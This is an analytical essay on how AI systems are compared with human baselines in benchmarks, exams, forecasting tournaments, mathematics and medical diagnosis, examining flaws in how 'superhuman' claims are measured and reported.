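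The organisers also estimated an "optimistic" human error rate from 204 of the same pictures that both annotators had labelled. Both were wrong on only five of these, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This estimate assumes that somebody always knows which annotator to believe, so it is closer to a ceiling for the pair than to a score they could have achieved together. A later study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), compared many networks with five trained people over the course of a year. The panel was still small, but large enough to see how much people differ.

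### The Atari tester and the record holders

In 2015, DeepMind compared a program that had learned to play Atari games from the screen with a professional games tester. Points mean different things in different games, so the researchers put each result on a common scale, the human-normalised score:

(machine − random) / (human − random)

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula as a percentage, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%.

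In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, random play scores 1.5 points and the tester scored 30.5. An agent called Rainbow-IQN later averaged about 175.5, which gives it a human-normalised score of (175.5 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5), or 600%. But the world record is 864 points. With the record in place of the tester's score, the agent's result is (175.5 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5), or 20%.

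Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester's score with the human world record for 58 games. On the old scale, where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, an earlier agent, had a median of about 200% on this scale. Rainbow-IQN, the best agent in the study, had a median of 3.1% when measured against the world records and beat them in only four games.

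The professional tester had practised each game for only about two hours. Agents commonly trained on 200 million frames of each game, which Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, converts to 38.5 days of continuous play, more than 450 times as much practice. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore list the professional's scores as the "beginner baseline".

How far the tester fell behind the best scores varied by game. In *Pong*, the tester's score was about 85% of the way from random play to the best possible score. In *Video Pinball*, random play earned 15,721 points, the tester 17,668 and the record holder more than 89 million. An agent needed only 1,947 points more than random play to reach "human level" in that game, and each further 1,947 points added another 100% to its human-normalized score. A few games like this can dominate the average across the collection,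 so many researchers report the median.

World records are a baseline that is unfair to AI agents. Rainbow-IQN's score is an average over 100 consecutive games, while a record is the best game any player has registered. Part of a record may be luck, as with the best of ten trained people. Record holders also played for hours, whereas researchers often stopped an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. To remove that disadvantage, Toromanoff and colleagues let agents play for up to 100 hours. Rainbow-IQN beat no records in 5 minutes, one in 30 minutes and four with the 100-hour limit.

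In 2020, an agent called Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set, and its developers called it superhuman. Fan objects that the tester's scores were too low to justify that label, and that Agent57 had used up to 100 billion frames, the equivalent of 52.7 years of play. Like Chollet, Fan wants learning efficiency to count as well as the final score.

Agent57 averaged 126% on the scale that uses world records. A few very high scores can raise the average, so it may not have beaten most of the records. Fan recommends reporting the average and the median together. Fan also helped develop a competing agent that has the highest average, at 154%, though another program has a higher median when scores are measured against the old tester's. The choice of baseline can therefore change how machines rank against each other as well as how they compare with people.

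### "Superhuman" language scores

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines human scores on tests of natural language understanding (NLU), mainly SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks, and SQuAD, in which the reader finds answers in Wikipedia passages. On six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, at least one of the five leading systems beat the human score. On the two versions of SQuAD, the best systems outscored people by 8.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

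People and systems had mostly answered different sets of questions. The systems took the full tests, while people took small samples, with only 100 questions for each of six tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, people scored 89.0% and the best system scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to which questions people happened to get.

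The answer keys also contained mistakes. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose a point. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the question writers' habits, including some of their mistakes, whereas the human workers saw about 20 or 30 practice examples.

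Another problem with SQuAD's first version was that the researchers took one worker's answer as the human attempt and used the other workers' answers as the key. Under the strictest scoring rule, a worker who highlighted "in 1997" where the others had highlighted "1997" would be marked wrong. The workers also had only about 24 seconds per question.

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay hurt the human scores too. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour, while those on several others earned $23.75. The suspicion is reasonable, but the effect of pay is unknown because nobody gave similar workers the same questions at different rates.

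Some of the methods probably raised the human scores. For most SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers took a majority vote, often among five workers. On six tasks, they also admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in training. These scores describe small, selected panels. For the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores instead. SuperGLUE's overall human score combines panel and individual results, so it is hard to say what kind of human performance a system has exceeded when it passes that score.

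Declerck and colleagues recommend that researchers train and pay people properly, describe who they were and how they worked, and publish each person's answers, which would let readers calculate the average, the best score and the majority vote. They also want AI systems to explain their answers before being called superhuman. This demand is less convincing because the experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can invent their explanations after the fact.

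They conclude that the evidence did not show superhuman language ability, or that people were still better. Language models have improved greatly since 2023 and may have widened their lead, but a wider lead does not correct a faulty answer key or show how people would have done on the questions they never saw.

### Placing a machine among many people

A single human score doesn't show how much people differ. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes reporting the share of people a machine outperforms. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would test each with several kinds of task. The human sample would be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States). People and machines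 would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

A machine that beats 70% of the sample on reasoning tasks would be at the 70th percentile for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues expect a machine that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real work. They describe one that exceeds the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the sample.

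That description is true of each faculty separately but can mislead about whole people. Someone who is weak at arithmetic may be excellent at reading others' feelings. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would fall below the median on all of them, so a machine at the median would match very few people on all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half.

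Burnell and colleagues set their highest level at the 99th percentile on every faculty. They prefer this to beating the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile still requires many participants, since in a sample of 200 it depends on the top two or three people. A representative sample also contains few specialists, so a machine could reach this level in problem solving and still be worse at mathematics than most professional mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

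They would test a machine together with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and people will use them together anyway. They acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They require at least that human participants get the same tools, but the test may then no longer measure the intended ability. If both sides may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory. To measure memory, an examiner has to take the search engine away from both.

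### What a report should disclose

A reader can judge a baseline only if the researchers describe it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) builds on their criticisms. Small samples are common and give noisy results, and recruitment can favour unusual people. Researchers also shorten tests to save money, or give people an interface designed for models. Some researchers claim that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

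STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and other organisations. It has two levels of disclosure for a human baseline.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
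| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access or design software | Incentives, and time spent on a typical question |

The question about resources lets readers check whether the people in the baseline were put at a disadvantage. Under STREAM, a report without a human baseline should give a reason, such as cost or legal limits, and offer another way to interpret the model's score.

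McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented study in which 15 biologists have eight hours, internet access without AI assistants, and a bonus for high scores. The biologists average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat that average, but the interval is too wide to be confident that the model is better than the average expert. With 60 similar biologists, the interval would narrow to about five points either way, and the model's lead would be clear. The model might still trail specialists in their own field, because the microbiologists in the example average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens.

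In safety testing, a weak human baseline makes a model look more capable than it is, and therefore more dangerous. A developer benefits from a weak baseline if it wants to advertise its model, but from a strong one if it wants the model to seem safe. Reporting who took part in the baseline makes either choice easier to notice.

STREAM assesses how well researchers report a test rather than how good the test was, so an honest account of a poor baseline can earn full credit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies that recommend ways to evaluate AI and found a similar emphasis. Of the 730 items it extracted, far more dealt with communication and reporting than with carrying out the tests.

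ImageNet's history suggests that disclosing how a human baseline was collected is not enough to prevent misquotation. The organisers published the number of annotators, how much they had practised, and both error rates. Other researchers still quoted the 5.1% error rate as human performance and left out the other annotator's 12%. Testing more people would have done more to prevent this mistake than reporting more detail, because researchers would have had a typical score to quote.

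### Testing people with AI

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to testing AI systems against people at all, because they argue it encourages developers to build replacements for workers. They would rather measure how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without one. The most accurate system is not always the best partner, since people may find it harder to predict when a complex system will be wrong. Ordinary tests also give little credit for asking a useful question or helping someone learn.

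Their suggested first study would use real problems from open-source software. Some participants would work alone, some would work with an AI system at the same time, and some would take turns with it. The system would also work alone. Besides counting solved problems, the researchers would record whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test participants without help before and after, to see whether working with the system had taught them anything.

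One objection is that this costs much more than running a model on a fixed set of questions, and that differences between people make the results hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues answer that simulated people could help with early screening, though not replace real participants, and that psychology has established methods for handling those differences. They would reserve full studies mainly for systems close to release.

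Another reply is that a team's score doesn't show what each member contributed, as when a person only relays a chess engine's moves. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep separate tests, which they say measure something different. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe by itself even though people supervise it and share the road with it.

The software study would also need the solo results to show whether working together had helped. It would have to report how experienced the participants were with AI too, since a skilled user and a beginner may get very different results from the same system.

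## Examinations, tournaments and open problems

Researchers can hire people to provide a human baseline, or they can use results people have already earned. Examiners and competition judges have marked thousands of candidates under published rules, and a famous open problem has a record of failed attempts. Most of these people were doing their best, which isn't always true of workers paid by the task. But examiners wrote their rules to compare people with one another, and the same rules can have a different effect when a machine takes the test.

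### Gold medals at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for students who have not yet started university. Contestants work alone with pen and paper. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems, worth seven points each. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its language models had solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year.

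Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 points in 2024 under much looser conditions. Experts translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems calculated for two to three days. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the 2025 model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. OpenAI said its model worked under the same limit.

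The mathematician Terence Tao, an IMO gold medallist, warned against simple comparisons between such results and students' scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces his argument, in which he imagines seven changes to the contest for a human team. He stressed that he was not criticising any particular result. The table compares six of these changes with what the two companies declared.

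| Tao's change for a human team | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Days for each question, or a machine that fits years of thought into the session | 4.5-hour limit, with extra "thinking time" for the model | 4.5-hour sessions, with a model that thinks for hours |
| The team leader rewrites the questions | Official text | Official text |
| Calculators, textbooks or the internet | A collection of good solutions to earlier problems | No tools or internet |
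| All six students work together | The model explores several solutions in parallel and combines them | No details |
| The leader gives hints | General tips on IMO problems | No details |
| The leader submits only the best solution | The model gives one final answer after exploring several | No details |

The seventh change is to withdraw without telling anyone if the students do badly. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI worked independently and had three former medallists mark its model's proofs. If OpenAI's model had failed, the company could have chosen not to disclose it.

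The students still write the solutions under all seven changes. But Tao argued that a team that could not reliably win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold under some of the changes.

The time limit is one rule whose meaning changes when it is applied to AI. Four and a half hours gives every student roughly the same amount of thinking, because each has one brain. A company can fit more computation into the same period by running more processors, which has much the same effect as Tao's time machine.

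An official mark also means less for a machine than for a student. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not check the system that produced them. Invigilators supervise the students, so a student's medal also certifies the conditions they worked under.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but denies that they change the conclusion much. It argues that almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly all the advantages Tao describes, except internet searches, proof-checking software and very obvious hints. This is a good argument against the idea that generous conditions alone can produce a gold medal. It doesn't answer Tao's narrower point, because the same conditions could easily make the difference between bronze and gold for students good enough to take part.

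The post also calls parallel work fair, because AI systems can work that way in real use. That reasoning applies when the question is whether AI systems can do a job, but a comparison of ability still depends on whether the score came from one attempt or the best of a thousand.

Practice is harder to call unfair, because human contestants also practise on old problems for years. OpenAI said its model was not built for the IMO, although Scientific American reports that the team had set out to train a model on the competition's problems.

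The 2025 IMO problems were also a poor measure of progress. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. A much better or worse model might have earned the same 35 points.

### Many attempts, one answer

Choosing the best of several attempts is common enough to have a name, "best-of-n". Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares it to several students who work separately and then submit only their best solution. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

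1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

In an invented example, a student has a 50% chance of solving each of six problems and needs to solve at least five for gold. The student will win gold in about 11% of contests. If four such students work separately, and someone always picks out a correct solution when there is one, their combined chance rises to 94% on each problem and 95% for gold, even though each student's ability is unchanged.

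The formula holds only if whoever chooses among the ten attempts can recognise a correct answer. Someone who chooses blindly still succeeds only 20% of the time. Recognising a correct proof takes mathematical skill, so a model that selects its own best attempt deserves more credit than one whose developers make the selection. Students also try several approaches and discard the bad ones. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for the sixth problem, and its lead researcher said it "knew" that it had no correct solution.

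The attempts also have to be independent. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others averages 20% too, but its score stays at 20% after ten attempts. Researchers who know only the average can't tell how much more attempts would help.

The same arithmetic applies when laboratories withdraw silently. If ten laboratories enter a contest, each with a 20% chance of gold, there is an 89% chance that at least one will win it. A reader who hears only from the winners will think the typical system is much better than it is.

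Organisers can at least limit the number of submissions. IOAI (2026), which runs an olympiad in artificial intelligence for students, set written rules that give AI entrants three problems in each six-hour window and up to 50 submissions per problem. If every submission returns a score that shows whether it worked, an entrant with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 50 attempts. Fifty is generous, but readers who know the limit can take it into account. The limit applies only to submissions, so a company running its own model may still be able to try many more solutions privately.

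### Full marks in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants earned all 42 points. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu then announced their models had done the same. GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help during the test and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

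These conditions address several of Tao's changes, particularly hints and rewritten questions, but not how much computation each model used or how many solutions it tried before submitting one.

The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said that all four scored 42. The test was informal, but it makes it less likely that the two announced scores were lucky exceptions.

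A perfect score also can't show whether a model is slightly better than the seven students or far beyond them, because no one can score above 42. To tell them apart, examiners would need harder problems or a different measure, such as the amount of computation used.

### A percentile depends on who else sat the exam

People often turn exam scores into percentiles, which can change even if every answer stays the same. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a US licensing test for lawyers. That model is several generations old, but the argument about its score is still instructive.

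Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could not find out how OpenAI had calculated GPT-4's percentile. The figure was suspect partly because GPT-4 had done much worse on other writing tests, such as a school exam in English literature, where it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. The closest match to OpenAI's claim was a table of results from the February bar exam in Illinois.

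GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, and its rank depended on which candidates Martínez compared it with. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score in the tables Martínez used was about 264 for February and 282 for July.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
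|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | | |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile and its table gives the 45th. The last step is easy to reproduce if we assume that 27% of first-time candidates fail, all with scores below GPT-4's. GPT-4 beats 62 of every 100 candidates, but 27 of those 62 failed and drop out of the comparison. It then beats 35 of the remaining 73, or 48%.

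The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute does not affect whether GPT-4 passed, because passing depends on a fixed mark. Candidates who passed are the right group for a comparison with qualified lawyers, and first-time candidates suit a comparison with law graduates. February candidates are a strange choice for either comparison. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found problems with how the researchers had marked the essays, so the essay percentiles may be wrong for every group.

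Martínez also argues that GPT-4 effectively had an open book in a closed-book exam, because it had learned from so much text. This objection is only partly right, because a closed-book exam is meant to test what candidates remember, and human students can memorise the rules too. The objection is stronger when applied to legal work, where a lawyer can look up the rule.

An Olympiad medalist's percentile also depends on the comparison group. About 8% of IMO contestants win gold, so the 2025 models were at roughly the 92nd percentile of contestants. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an estimate that only about 20 of the 17 million American high-school students are good enough to win gold, which would put the same score above the 99.999th percentile of those students.

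### Professional forecasters against bots

Exam questions can leak into a model's training data. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem with tournaments in which people and AI systems, or "bots", give probabilities for outcomes that are not yet known, such as a company's next sales figures.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not receive. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

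On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave the actual outcome a probability *b* and the professionals gave it *h*, the bots' score against them is

100 × ln(b / h)

A score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

The professionals led the bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 that summer.

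If the summer teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. But Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest real advantage. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

People still led the individual rankings. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. These rankings are less reliable than the team results because more competitors means more chances for a lucky result, and in spring they also depended on how many questions each competitor answered. One bot came 15th on total points that season because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions, although only four competitors in the top 20 had a higher average.

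The result also depends on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the near-tie applies to the ten best bots.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's article *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the institute's test, ForecastBench, compares a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so this puts the model at a disadvantage. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the best systems had probably caught up anyway.

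Parity between AI systems and humans may be weaker evidence of forecasting skill if both can see a good answer. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that 442 did worse than the market price they were shown and none demonstrably beat it. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have outscored most of the field. Metaculus prevents at least one form of copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts.

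These tournaments also cover a narrow range of questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top people on ordinary questions, but that researchers do not yet know how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Open problems and the human head start

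Mathematicians working on an open problem can take years and use books, computers and colleagues, none of which Olympiad students are allowed. They are therefore about the least handicapped people to compare with a machine. When a machine solves a problem they could not, a slow buzzer or a short time limit cannot explain their failure. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

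In October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, in 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results. Some results were full solutions and others were partial progress. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

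OpenAI disclosed that its model had tried 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly 9% of them. Without the total, readers could have thought that it solved almost everything it attempted. Publishing it avoided the "silent withdrawal" on Tao's list, in which failed attempts go unreported.

One remaining inequality is the number of problems each side can try. Suppose a mathematician works seriously on ten open problems in a career and solves five. The machine's success rate is far lower, yet it has 372 groups of results to the mathematician's five. The mathematician chose the problems carefully, which is itself a skill, while the machine could try thousands. The total measures how much mathematics the machine can produce, not who would do better on a given problem.

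The amount of computation is easier to estimate. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of computing at ChatGPT Pro's thinking rate. If the failures took as long, the whole project needed about 12,000 such hours, or 32 for each group of results. That is little compared with the years a mathematician might spend on one problem, although an hour of computing is not equivalent to an hour of human thought. Shaw (2026), in *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families*, reports that a group called AGMAI wants rules requiring companies to disclose their prompts and computing costs, which would make such estimates more reliable.

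Open problems differ most in how much human effort they have received. Many specialists have worked on some for decades, while others appeared at the end of a paper and were never revisited. When an AI system solves a neglected problem, the result may show only that nobody had spent a week on it before. A fair summary of a large release would therefore report results separately for problems with a long record of serious attempts.

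Selection also biases comparisons on open problems against people. A problem is open only if every human attempt has failed, so people score zero on a list of open problems by definition. The list leaves out the many problems people have solved, and the machine learned from those solutions.

### Research problems that people had already solved

First Proof, a nonprofit project run by mathematicians, tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the models can't have seen the answers. In the October 2026 round (First Proof, 2026), five systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and systems lost points for wrong answers.

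GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems by itself, for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses the same model, solved nine for $1,888, or 52 times as much. The harness calls the model many times and checks the work, so extra attempts produce extra solutions, as the formula predicts when a system can recognise a good answer. A system based on the downloadable model Kimi K3 spent about $2,000 and solved none, so spending alone doesn't explain the successes.

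Here the selection effect favours people. The human score is ten out of ten by definition, because someone had to solve each problem before it could enter the test. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven problems in the June round. Husain's article on that round was headlined *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, but no mathematician sat the test. The human score combines the work of different specialists, each counted for a problem they were known to have solved, with no 24-hour limit.

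First Proof therefore can't rank a model against a mathematician any more than a list of open problems can. To make that comparison, researchers would have to give the ten problems to mathematicians who had not seen them, with the same 24 hours and their usual books and software. Most of the mathematicians would probably do badly on problems outside their own fields.

### Do these results show memory or reasoning?

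A sceptic could say that machines solve open problems because they remember more mathematics, not because they reason better. No mathematician has read the whole literature, and a solution may need a result from a field the specialists don't know. Whether such a memory should count as intelligence is a separate dispute, but the sceptic's claim can be tested against the evidence.

AI systems scored seven to nine out of ten on First Proof, whose answers had not been published, which is evidence that they were not only recalling answers. Their results on the new problems at the 2026 olympiad are also evidence of this, unless those problems closely resembled old ones. An open problem leaves even less to recall, unless someone had already solved it in a forgotten paper.

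The models' recall of the literature was also far from perfect. Husain reports that in the June round they made false statements even when told to check their references. In October, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions. A system whose main strength was recalling papers should have been better at citing them. This evidence is not decisive, because models, like people, can recall a theorem without recalling its source.

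Recall may explain much of the model's lead over people who reason equally well, although recalling facts is not enough for a proof. A model may recall a useful theorem without searching the literature. A search helps mathematicians only if they already suspect that such a theorem exists and know what another field calls it.

Researchers could measure this by giving some mathematicians an assistant that finds relevant theorems but never suggests a proof, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who work without it. A large gain would mean that much of the machine's advantage came from recall. The machine should also work with and without the assistant, for the same reason that both sides needed the calculator in the planning example.

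Even if the assistant made no difference, a machine could succeed without reasoning better than a mathematician. It could make a thousand attempts, each with worse reasoning than the mathematician's, and identify the one that worked. Researchers would therefore also have to report how often a single attempt succeeds.

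## Comparisons with professionals at work

A mathematician working on an open problem can consult any book or colleague, but researchers who test other professionals often take such help away. Whether that is a mistake depends on the decision the test should inform. A hospital that might replace a doctor with a program needs to know how well the doctor performs with the usual aids. A hospital that might give its doctors the program as a tool should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Removing aids makes sense only for testing a claim that the program is better at diagnosis itself. Even then, it affects the doctor more, because a language model keeps whatever it has absorbed from the medical literature.

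### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In 2025, Microsoft announced a system called MAI-DxO that diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built the test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the requests, and another grades the diagnosis.

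Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases through a text chat. MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model, OpenAI's o3, plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
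|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than the quality of their tools.

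The doctors might have found the answers online, but that risk only justified keeping them away from the published cases. Microsoft could have supplied an offline library of textbooks and guidelines, or used cases that the journal had not yet printed. Testing the 21 doctors, all generalists, without outside help is reasonable for a claim about their own ability, but it does not support a claim about medical practice, where, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, doctors look things up, ask colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists.

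The doctors also worked quickly, spending an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Doctors who met these patients in a hospital would probably have thought about them for much longer.

Pitting a panel of five against doctors working alone made little difference to the accuracy comparison, since o3 scored 78.6% without the panel. The panel added only about three points and mainly saved money. One model played all five roles, so they shared the same knowledge, whereas a cardiologist and an oncologist know different things and a real team could gain more from working together. Nori and colleagues ask whether the proper comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital team.

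Even the most accurate doctor scored only 41%, below the older model GPT-4o at 49.3%, so a textbook alone would probably not have reversed the result. The fourfold figure still applies only to generalists without references diagnosing cases chosen for their difficulty. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so a program that suspected a rare disease in everyone could do well on this test but cause a great deal of harm in an ordinary clinic.

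### Trials in which doctors keep their aids

Researchers at Google had measured how much references help clinicians diagnose cases from the same journal. In a 2025 *Nature* study by McDuff and colleagues, 20 clinicians read complete case reports and listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each. They first worked unaided, then revised their lists using either search engines and standard references or those plus Google's language model.

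| Condition | Correct diagnosis on the list |
|---|---|
| Clinicians unaided | About 34% |
| Clinicians with search and references | 44% |
| Clinicians with search, references and the model | 52% |
| Model alone | 59% |

The model led unaided clinicians by 25 points, and giving the clinicians search and references cut that lead by about 10. Some of their gain may have come from considering the case a second time, since they always made their unaided list first. If references added the same 10 points to the score of Microsoft's doctors, MAI-DxO would still lead them by 50 points or more. This estimate is rough, because listing ten possible diagnoses from a complete report is easier than reaching a single diagnosis from a few sentences.

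A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool should compare the 44% with ordinary references to the 52% with the model added. The model's solo score cannot replace that comparison, as Goh and colleagues showed in a 2024 randomised trial. All 50 doctors in the trial had their usual references. Those who also had GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its instructions carefully, while the doctors had no training in how to use it, which may partly explain why doctors with GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

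The same group got a different result in 2025, when it tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors using ordinary references, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent roughly two minutes longer on each case.

The gap between a model and its users can be much larger for people without medical training. Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 35%. They did no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Users of the models left out important details and sometimes ignored good suggestions.

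All these trials used written cases. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 real visits, so it comes closer to the decision about whether to use a tool. Some clinicians had an assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, but the study did compare the tool with the care that patients would otherwise have received. It did not test whether the model could have run the clinic.

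### Twelve accountants without AI

Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI work and sells data and services to businesses, published a similar contest in October 2026. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) reports that 12 accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100%. Mercor also wrote the tasks, which were simplified versions of its own accounting test. It benefits when companies take such tests seriously, though Barton writes that Mercor considered withholding the results for fear that people would misread them.

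The accountants were all licensed and had about five and a half years' experience on average, although they are called "junior" in the headline. They did the month-end close of a fictional company's books in four scenarios. In each one they had to find the right numbers in a large set of files, do the calculations and hand in a table. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude made 20 attempts, finished each in under ten minutes and got full marks every time. At the median wage for American accountants, each correct item cost 49 times as much from a person as from Claude.

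Twelve people is a small group, but the gap is far too large to blame on an unlucky sample. The conditions explain more of it, because Mercor originally wrote the tasks to make AI models fail. The tasks contained hidden requirements that built on one another, and one missed number could ruin most of an answer. The task writers expected an accountant at this level to score only 30% to 55%, and one of them said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results".

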